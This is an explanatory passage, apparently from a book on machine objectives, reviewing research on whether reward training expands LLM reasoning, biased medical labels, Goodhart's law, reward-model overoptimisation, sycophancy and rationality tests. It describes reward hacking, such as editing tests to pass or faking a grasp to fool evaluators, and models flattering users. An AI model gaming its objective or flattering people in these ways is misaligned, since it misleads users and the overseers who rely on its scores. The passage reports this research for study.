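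advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one solution out of eight is correct, it has an advantage of about 2.6, and each wrong solution has an advantage of about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing directly from the problem.

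Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the model starts out with a great deal of human knowledge. The training might give it new abilities, or it might only make the model use its existing abilities more often. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is

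1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%, of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

A model can therefore get much better at single attempts while solving fewer problems when given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each problem in a set 2% of the time. After training, it solves 60% of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the others.

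| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 99% |
| Trained model | 54% | 60% |

### Whether the base model could already do it

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after reward training, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. For programming and pictures, the starting models had already had some training beyond text prediction. The trained models did better on single attempts, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of questions called Minerva, the largest starting model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

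In another run, the share of training problems that a model solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what current reward training can achieve. They contrasted this with distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled model did better than its base model however many attempts the two were given.

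Averages can hide which problems a model gains and loses, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, counted them one by one. They gave models up to 16,384 attempts per question on tasks that included mathematics, logic, science and programming. One test concerned ProRL, a small model that NVIDIA had trained with reward for an unusually long time to show that doing so adds abilities. (Four of the paper's authors had also worked on ProRL.) The second version of ProRL and the model it started from compared as follows:

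| | ProRL solved it | ProRL did not |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model solved it | 2,388 | 175 |
| Starting model did not | 48 | 793 |

Some of these changes must be luck, since a model can miss a problem that it solves only once in several thousand attempts. But luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and ProRL lost more than three problems for each one it gained. The "leash" in the title refers to this tendency to stay close to the starting model.

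Training could still greatly improve results on single attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier version of ProRL solved 96% of the problems on its first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved all of them. On three other tasks, the trained model stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts, so the limit set by the starting model isn't absolute.

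### Why rare solutions disappear

Training can make a model lose a correct solution even when it never rewards a wrong one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) considers problems that a model solves only occasionally. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and writes eight solutions, all eight fail 92% of the time, and the model gets no direct feedback. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same network and may make the correct solution even rarer before the model has produced it often enough for the reward to strengthen it.

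Longer training might reverse the loss, according to Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*. They analysed how reward changes the score that a model gives to each possible next step, where a higher score means a higher probability. In a simplified setting, where training compares each reward with the average, the expected change in a step's score is proportional to

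π · (*r* − *r̄*),

where π is the probability of the step, *r* is the average reward after taking it, and *r̄* is the average over all steps.

Say a model has three ways to begin a problem. It picks a familiar approach 60% of the time, and this works 80% of the time. It picks a second approach, which never works, 39% of the time, and a third, which always works, 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.49. The familiar approach gets a push of 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.49) = 0.186, and the third gets 0.01 × (1 − 0.49), or about 0.005. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the third approach becomes less likely at first, even though it is the best.

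Yao and colleagues call this the exploitation stage. An exploration stage can follow once the useless approach is gone. If the model now picks the familiar approach 99% of the time and the best one 1% of the time, the average reward is 0.802. The familiar approach earns slightly less than that, so its score falls and the gap between the two approaches' scores narrows.

The two-stage account explains how studies could find both shrinking and growing abilities. But the second stage can happen only if the model still sometimes tries the best approach after the first, and it will hardly ever try an approach whose probability has fallen to one in a million. Wu and colleagues also followed a small model through 300 steps of training. On two of six benchmarks, the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts rose partway through and then fell below where it had started, the reverse of the order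 the account predicts. This doesn't refute the account, because all 300 steps may have belonged to the first stage.

### What pass@k counts as an ability

A model can also get a right answer by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on probability problems that had only 30 different answers among them. Picking from those answers at random would produce the right one within 256 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. The starting model solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts at each, but this is poor evidence that it could reason about probability.

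Dragoi and colleagues propose counting the problems that a model solves on at least a given fraction of its attempts. They also show that pass@k is a weighted average of these counts over all fractions. With 256 attempts, about 92% of the weight goes to fractions below 1%, so the measure says almost nothing about reliability. On problems of types that differed from those in training, their measure reversed the verdict:

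| Model | Solved at least 20% of the time | Solved at least 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| After standard reward training | 22.7% | 12.0% |

These are averages over five kinds of math problem, for a model with 7 billion parameters. Most of the reward methods tested improved reliability, but one made the model worse than the starting model on a different benchmark.

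Guessing also affects one of Wu and colleagues' results. On a set of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the starting model solved 93.3% when given 8,192 attempts at each problem, and an earlier version of ProRL solved 83.3%. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve nearly all the problems in that many attempts. A model can therefore score higher just by varying its guesses more.

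Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues also found it in programming, where a solution has to pass every test and a lucky guess is very unlikely. They also read the base model's solutions to 25 easy-looking problems that it rarely got right, and for 24 of them found at least one solution with valid reasoning.

The right measure depends on whether someone can recognise a correct answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can run 256 attempts and keep the one that passes. A patient given 256 different diagnoses has no such test, and would be better off with a model that is usually right the first time.

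### Keeping old solutions and finding new ones

If training loses rare solutions because the model gets too little feedback on them, then protecting them should help. Zhou tried this with a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters. Before training on a problem, the method samples eight solutions from the base model. If any is correct, training proceeds as usual. If none is, the training code ignores the reward and pulls the model back towards the base model's probabilities. On a set of olympiad problems, the results were:

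| Model | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| Ordinary reward training | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| Training with protection | 29.0% | 73.0% |

Ordinary training lowered the total at 256 attempts only slightly here, by about as much as repeated runs differed. Protection improved both scores in all three runs. Zhou attributes this to problems that the base model rarely solves, although the paper's counts of lost problems are not fully consistent. The method mainly helps avoid losing abilities, and Zhou does not claim that it finds solutions absent from the base model.

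Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to give models new abilities. They gave each model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the problems at the edge of its ability. They then trained it on 20 to 43 solutions to such problems, written by a teacher model, before applying reward training. Each model went through three rounds of this process. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases a base model had failed to solve a problem, and after the three rounds the models succeeded in 226 of them.

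We can't credit this to reward alone, because the teacher's solutions may have contained ideas that the models lacked. Cai and colleagues compared the full method only with the base models and with ordinary reward training, so their results don't separate the effect of reward from that of the teacher's solutions. The baseline scores are also suspiciously low. One of the base models solved no problems from the 2024 AIME on its first attempt, whereas DeepSeek, which made it, reported a score of 86%. Perhaps the tests cut off long solutions. If so, some of the improvement may have come from learning to answer within the length limit.

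### What small models can show about large ones

The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. Leading companies train much bigger models with far more computing power, often on multi-step tasks that involve using tools. Yue and colleagues left open whether more reward training would eventually surpass the base model, and suggested that interaction with an environment might help.

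Larger models had smaller losses in Wu and colleagues' results. The two models with 14 billion parameters each lost 23 problems, while one gained 8 and the other 16. Larger models may keep more of their abilities, but the models' developers also used different training methods, and some of the benchmarks left little room for gains.

It is also hard to say when a solution is "already in" the base model. AlphaGo Zero's first, random network could in principle have made any legal move. If a game required 100 moves from one player, with about 250 choices each time, random play would produce a particular winning sequence about once in 10²⁴⁰ attempts. That remote possibility doesn't mean the random network already knew how to play. Yue and colleagues restrict their claim about language models to numbers of attempts that are practical to run. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends partly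 on how many attempts the base model is allowed.

Greater reliability on short tasks can also create abilities on long ones. If a task has 100 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes it about once in 38,000 attempts, so it would probably fail even with 256 tries. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. Testing the whole task would therefore reveal a new ability, even though tests of single steps would show only that training had made the model more consistent.

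None of this evidence shows that a trained model can't surpass its designers. Every experiment compares a trained model with its own base model, and a base model's best attempts may be better than anything its designers could do.

### Problems that a model writes for itself

Reward training on language models usually relies on problems that people have collected. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues (some of whom had worked with Yue) had a model write its own. The model proposes a short program in the programming language Python, together with an input. A computer runs the program, which confirms that the problem is valid and gives the correct output. The same model then has to solve one of three kinds of problem:

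- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- Given some inputs and outputs, write the program.

The model earns one reward for correct solutions and another for proposing useful problems. A proposed problem earns nothing if the model always or never solves it. Otherwise, it earns 1 minus the success rate, so a problem that the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. This has a similar effect to self-play in Go, where the opponent gets stronger as the player does.

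Zhao and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in code. Its average score on mathematics and programming tests rose by about 10 percentage points, to slightly above the scores of similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. It improved at mathematics even though it had practised only on programs. Larger models gained more, from about 6 points at 3 billion parameters to 13 at 14 billion.

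The "zero" in the title means that the training used no problems collected by people, but the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code. Zhao and colleagues also chose the three kinds of problem and the reward. They didn't need to know the answers, because running a program gives the right output whether or not they could have worked it out themselves. Many things people want from machines can't be checked this way. For example, someone training a model to write persuasive essays has to supply a judge, whose weaknesses can affect what the model learns.

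## Studies of objectives that miss what people meant

The same records can often supply several labels for a model to predict, and two medical studies show how much can depend on which one the designers choose. In one study, the label kept an algorithm from doing what hospitals wanted, while in the other it led a program to find signs of pain that doctors' standard method had missed.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

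Many American hospitals offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The researchers had its inputs, objective and predictions for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital, along with the patients' later medical records.

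The hospital's system automatically selected patients whose risk scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The software did not use race as an input. The disparity arose because the software was trained to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and they pointed to barriers to care and differences in how doctors treat Black patients as reasons.

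The algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But a simulation replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest.

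| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models was the best at finding what its own label measured. They looked similar on the usual tests of accuracy, which helps explain how a reasonable developer could choose cost as the label and not notice the problem.

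Doctors made the final decision about many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among people with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers to replace the label with a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, the measured bias fell by 84%. The inputs and training method stayed the same. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a later method that identified the biased label in a similar dataset using data from only 1,024 patients.

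### Learning from patients instead of radiologists

Ziad Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan, who both worked on that audit, also worked on a 2021 study of knee arthritis. Radiologists grade its severity from X-rays, using a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the study reported much more pain than other patients, and the grades accounted for only 9% of the difference. Most of the extra pain therefore seemed to come from something outside the knee, such as stress.

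The researchers trained a network to predict patients' own pain scores, using 25,049 X-ray images from 2,877 people, and tested it on 1,295 others. Radiologists' grades might have been the natural label to choose, but a network trained on them would mostly learn to detect what radiologists already see. The network's predictions accounted for 43% of the racial difference in pain, so the X-rays contained signs of pain that the standard grades left out. The network also predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial group, which is evidence that it wasn't simply inferring a patient's race from the image.

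The training data mattered as well as the label. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training set, the network explained only about half as much of the disparity as networks trained on equally large but diverse sets. Even with the full training set, the network accounted for just 16% of the overall variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades. The researchers couldn't tell which features of the knee it was using, and nobody had yet tested whether using its predictions to guide treatment would help patients.

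The network learned from pain scores that people supplied, but it still did better than the experts. It found a connection between X-rays and pain that neither the patients, who couldn't read an X-ray, nor the radiologists, who couldn't feel the pain, had made. The hospital software fell short of what its designers intended because of the label they chose. This had little to do with their abilities, since they could have chosen a better label and eventually did.

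### Goodhart's law

Cost and illness usually rise together, so cost is a decent measure of illness until someone uses it to choose patients. Goodhart's law is the general version of this problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975, though the familiar wording came later. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways it can happen, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied them to language models:

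- Regressional. A score is partly luck, so the option with the highest score is usually not as good as it looks.
- Extremal. The measure works in the ordinary range but not beyond it. Longer answers may be better up to a point and worse after that.
- Causal. Something else produces both the high score and the quality. Well-informed people may write longer answers, but padding an answer doesn't make it better informed.
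- Adversarial. The system manipulates the measurement, for example by editing the tests it is supposed to pass.

Luck alone can't make more optimisation harmful. Suppose that true quality X and the error Z are independent, both follow a bell curve, and both average zero. The expected quality of an option with a given score is then

score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If quality and error vary equally, an option that scores 10 has an expected quality of 5, and one that scores 8 has an expected quality of 4. The scores overstate expected quality, but the higher-scoring option is still expected to be better. True quality falls as the score rises only if one of the other mechanisms is involved or the errors follow a different distribution.

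### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

Such a fall can happen when the objective leaves out something valuable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four quantities, but attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the quantities can add up to at most 100. Well-being is hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the system's objective.

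Say the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being. If the system raises the first pair together at the expense of the other, it passes through these states:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

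Optimizing the incomplete objective helps at first, because the site had too little revenue and engagement. After the second row, every improvement in the objective makes the overall outcome worse. The last step gives up 2 units of what the objective omits to gain 0.14 units of what it includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem makes this general. Let *s* be a state of the world with L attributes that a person values, let U(*s*) be its total value, and let C(*s*) ≤ 0 describe which states are possible. The machine's objective rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. Then for any level of value *u*, however terrible, fully optimising the objective eventually brings U(*s*) down to *u* or below, provided that the neglected attributes can get bad enough. This holds whatever method the machine uses to optimise. The theorem relies on several assumptions:

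- More of any attribute is always better for the person, but it also uses up some of what is possible, so the attributes compete.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a typical reason.
- The machine pushes its objective all the way to its limit.
- Nobody ever changes the objective or turns the machine off.

The last two assumptions are the easiest to doubt, because a training run normally stops long before anything reaches a limit and companies often revise their objectives. A designer who stopped at the second row of the table would have been very pleased with the machine. But the theorem does show that a roughly right objective won't necessarily stay roughly right as the optimiser becomes more powerful.

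Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The first is for the machine to leave unchanged every attribute that its objective omits. If its objective values the included attributes correctly, such a machine can only improve matters, but keeping the omitted attributes fixed is hard when nobody can list them. The second is for people to keep updating the objective to cover whatever matters most at the moment. This works if the machine wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several other proposals that limit how strongly a system optimises.

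An objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a designer who gives a machine a small reward for reaching an intermediate state on the way to the real goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but the machine must then wait 1,000 steps before trying again, while the intermediate state earns 5 points for every step the machine stays there. Pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 points per step, so the best policy is to stay in the intermediate state forever, even though its reward is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal.

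### Turning approval into an objective

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers of language models often let people's choices stand in for one. Evaluators see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. A common version gives each reply a score *r* such that

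probability that evaluators prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r_A* − *r_B*))).

The evaluators' mistakes enter the objective through this formula. Suppose that when two replies are equally accurate, evaluators pick the more flattering one 55% of the time. To match their choices, the reward model has to give flattery a bonus of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points. A model that imitated the evaluators would pick the flattering reply 55% of the time, but one that maximised the score would flatter at every opportunity, because flattery always earns the bonus.

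Real evaluators have this bias. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analyzed about 15,000 comparisons and estimated that matching a user's beliefs raised a reply's chance of being preferred by about 6%, according to a summary in *PARROT* (2025). Evaluators can also be fooled into thinking a task is done when it isn't. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without grasping it.

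The objective can therefore differ from what people want because the reward model predicts the evaluators' choices wrongly or because the evaluators choose wrongly.

### How far approval can be pushed

Gao and colleagues measured the first of these gaps in 2022, using GPT-3 models that are now very old. Paying people to judge enough replies would have cost too much, so they had a large reward model stand in for the human evaluators and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by the large one, optimised a language model against these imperfect copies, and measured how the gold score changed.

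They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-*n*, generates *n* replies and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. To measure how far either method had moved the model from its starting point, they used *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gold score, starting from zero, fitted these formulas:

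best-of-*n*: R = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: R = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α reflects how quickly quality improves at first and β how strongly over-optimisation drags it down. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the peak:

| Method | Distance at the peak | Gold score at the peak | Distance at which all gains are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | 2 times the peak distance |
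| Reinforcement learning | e^(α/β − 1) | β · e^(α/β − 1) | about 2.7 times the peak distance |

For best-of-*n*, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If α were 0.8 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 0.8 when *d* = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 replies. Picking the best of 60,000 would lower the gold score to 0.53, even though the reward model would give the chosen reply a higher score than it gave the best of 150.

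One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 replies was "A sponge", which had a good gold score. With 100 replies to choose from, the reward model preferred a description of a tornado. Its own score for that reply was almost four times as high as for the sponge, but the gold score was below zero. (With 30,000 replies it settled on a pothole, which the gold model liked, so single questions are much noisier than the averages.)

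Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

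Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models were barely better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point worked no better than stopping early. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model *k* times during training should add β*d* log *k* to the final score, though they did not test this.

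Gao and colleagues' results don't cover the evaluators' own errors, because they defined the gold model as correct. A perfect reward model would remove the over-optimisation they measured but would still reproduce every bias of the people it had learned from.

### Flattery

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, is now one of the better-measured results of imperfect objectives. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 102 models from 17 companies the same 60 messages, in which a user is leaning one way on a decision. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. They found no significant trend in either direction since 2024. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research in which AI systems giving personal advice approved of users' actions more often than humans did, even when those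 actions were unsafe or unethical.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of flattery. Most of the flattery was present before training on human preferences began, which is evidence against the usual view that human approval causes it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the measures of agreeing with opinions and of flattering people in personal matters, the big increase came earlier, when the models learned to imitate example conversations that the developers had selected.

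Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of data may be more to blame than users' tastes. However, the models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the developers of at least one, Tülu 3, used an AI judge to label preferences. The result is therefore weaker evidence about training on real people's approval, where Sharma and colleagues found a bias directly.

A simple instruction can reduce flattery considerably. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, told a model to put accuracy before agreement and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the model was 81.9% accurate with the instruction and 59.6% accurate without it. But in experiments with about 400 people, users found the more accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, and trusted it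 less. A company that trained a model on those ratings would teach it to be less accurate.

Users don't want unlimited flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated an even more flattering chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. Companies may already have settled near the level of flattery that users like best, which would explain why it has persisted without growing.

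In some settings, flattery also does less harm than experts expect. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest or how much to give away. Most of the experts they surveyed expected a flattering chatbot to push people with opposite leanings further apart. Instead, the chatbot brought their choices closer together and made answers slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. A biased adviser can still pass on useful information, particularly to people who expect the bias.

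Flattery is a mild case of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines reward hacking as the range in which a higher proxy score means a lower true reward. In programming, an example is code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The remedies that have worked in these cases either improve the information in the objective or limit how hard the system pursues it. Better labels worked for the hospital software, and larger reward models and earlier stopping worked for Gao and colleagues. Using more computing power to pursue the same flawed objective makes the problem worse.

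### Whether it is rational to pursue the wrong objective well

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell begin with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved because his food did too. Whatever granted the wish did exactly what he asked. On Hume's view of reason, that was not irrational, and neither was what the hospital software did. Its goal was to predict cost, and it did so well for Black and White patients alike. The people who thought predicting cost was good enough made the mistake. On this view, a bad objective makes a machine less useful, or even dangerous, but no less rational.

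The other answer, in line with Russell and Subramanian's standard, is that a machine's rationality depends on how well it solves its designer's problem. If the hospital's problem is to find the sickest patients, a program that finds the most expensive ones is a poor solution, even if it predicts cost accurately. Someone who agrees with Parfit could go further and call a machine irrational if it kept turning food into gold while a man starved, even if he had asked it to.

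The first answer fits better with how people talk about one another. Nobody calls a chess player irrational for winning a game that their coach wanted them to lose. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the software should care about the second answer. The two sides mostly disagree about whose goal to use as the standard, and once someone specifies that goal, they can agree on how well the machine meets it.

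Whether a model's answers count as coherent can depend on the standard used to judge them. When researchers describe a quarrel to a model first from one person's side and then from the other's, models often flatter both people by telling them they did nothing wrong. These replies contradict each other if they express the model's beliefs about the quarrel, but they are consistent if they are attempts to please whoever is asking.

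Samuel claimed that people supply all of a machine's aims. In the hospital case, people specified the wrong aim. No developer had to specify flattery as a goal, and many have tried to remove it. It still came from people, through the conversations they wrote and the replies they preferred. Samuel was therefore right about where such aims come from, but wrong if he meant that the programmer must have intended them.

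## Tests of rational choice and judgement in language models

Since 2023 researchers have given language models many of the experiments that economists and psychologists designed to catch human inconsistency. The models do well when they choose between goods or gambles, and worse when they estimate probabilities or their own abilities. Language models learn from text written by people, who contradict themselves, so the models should do badly on these experiments if inconsistent people can build only inconsistent machines.

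### Dividing a budget

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, tested GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT. In each round the model had 100 points to divide between two goods at stated prices. In one version the goods were risky investments. In the other three they were money today and money in a month, money for the model and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The model played 25 rounds of each version, and Chen and colleagues ran the series 100 times. They also ran a parallel experiment with 347 Americans.

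Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in all four versions on the efficiency index, where 1 means no contradictions. It scored higher than the human subjects, but it became significantly less consistent when the instructions gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, even though it could afford the same bundles. It also did worse when it had to pick from 11 listed bundles.

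Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated two of the versions with four newer models. The last row of the table gives the range of average scores in comparable experiments on people.

| | Risky investments | Sharing with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 0.980 | 0.994 |
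| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| People | 0.881 to 0.980 | 0.860 to 0.967 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did better than Chen and colleagues' human subjects on both tasks, Qwen did better on sharing, and Llama did worse on risk. Llama and Qwen became less consistent when they had to make all 25 decisions in one reply, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were not affected. Telling a model to act as a mathematician, or as someone of a particular age or sex, did not change its score. However, Andrews cites another 2025 study in which assigning expert roles substantially reduced consistency.

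A simple rule, such as spending 50 points on each good every time, would earn a perfect score, and Andrews suggests that tests with more goods would be more demanding. Still, random choices scored significantly lower than all four models, and the human subjects could have used the same rule. The best models seem to apply one policy every time, which was also the advantage Goldberg's formulas had over the clinicians.

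### Circular preferences

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published sets of gambles that can lead people to have circular preferences. In one set, the first gamble offers a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. Each of the next four offers a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize, ending with an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Someone who ignores small differences in probability will prefer the first gamble to the second, the second to the third, and so on, because the prize is larger each time. But 11/24 is noticeably better than 7/24, so they may also prefer the last gamble to the first.

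Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave gambles like these to ten Llama models, five of them base models and five tuned for conversation. The models made 60,000 choices in total. A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so Song and colleagues tested how often it chose each gamble. If it draws a consistent ranking at random each time, then for any three gambles

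P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

A model that chose A over B and B over C 80% of the time, but A over C only 40% of the time, would break this rule, since 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2. A second test checked whether the model's more frequent choices formed a cycle.

Only 11 of the 600 tests gave substantial evidence against consistency. All 11 involved models tuned for conversation, and seven involved the smaller version of Llama 3. Six came from questions that used both percentages and dollar signs; other questions described the same gambles with fractions or plain numbers.

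The base models' clean record is weaker evidence of rational choice than it seems, because a model that ignored the gambles and always picked the first one listed would also have one. Song and colleagues asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, so such a model would choose each gamble half the time, and 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is well below the limit of 1. The models also had to answer with a single symbol, which left no room for reasoning.

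*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models on a much wider range of outcomes. It asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, using 500 short descriptions that ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Random answers would produce cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

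Larger models did not become more consistent in every way. When they chose between money now and money later, a hyperbolic curve fitted their choices better than it fitted those of smaller models. People discount the future in much the same way, and it leads them to change their minds. Suppose an agent values an amount of money *d* days away at

amount / (1 + 0.2*d*).

An agent that discounts hyperbolically might prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which it values at about $92. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because it values them at about $15.30 and $14.30. After 30 days, it will regret having agreed to wait. An agent that discounts by the same percentage every day never reverses its preference in this way.

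A model's preferences can also be free of cycles and still conflict with its answers about them. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Asked directly, the same model may answer that it does not value one country's people above another's. Presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted it to make such trades. Models' preferences became more alike as the models grew, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learn from overlapping text.

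### What changes when a model reasons first

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether this makes their choices more rational, using Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 models. The comparison is easy with Qwen3 because users can switch its reasoning off.

They wrote a test for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. To test completeness, they asked the same question twice with the options swapped, and to test transitivity, they looked for cycles among three options. To test continuity, they had the model choose between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid $30 or $10, raising the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. A consistent agent switches to the gamble once and doesn't switch back. To test independence, they checked whether adding the same possible outcome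 to both options reversed the model's choice.

In every family tested, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often. In the continuity and independence tests, however, the model's instructions were to maximise its money, so those two tests mostly measured whether it could do the arithmetic for a goal that someone else had set.

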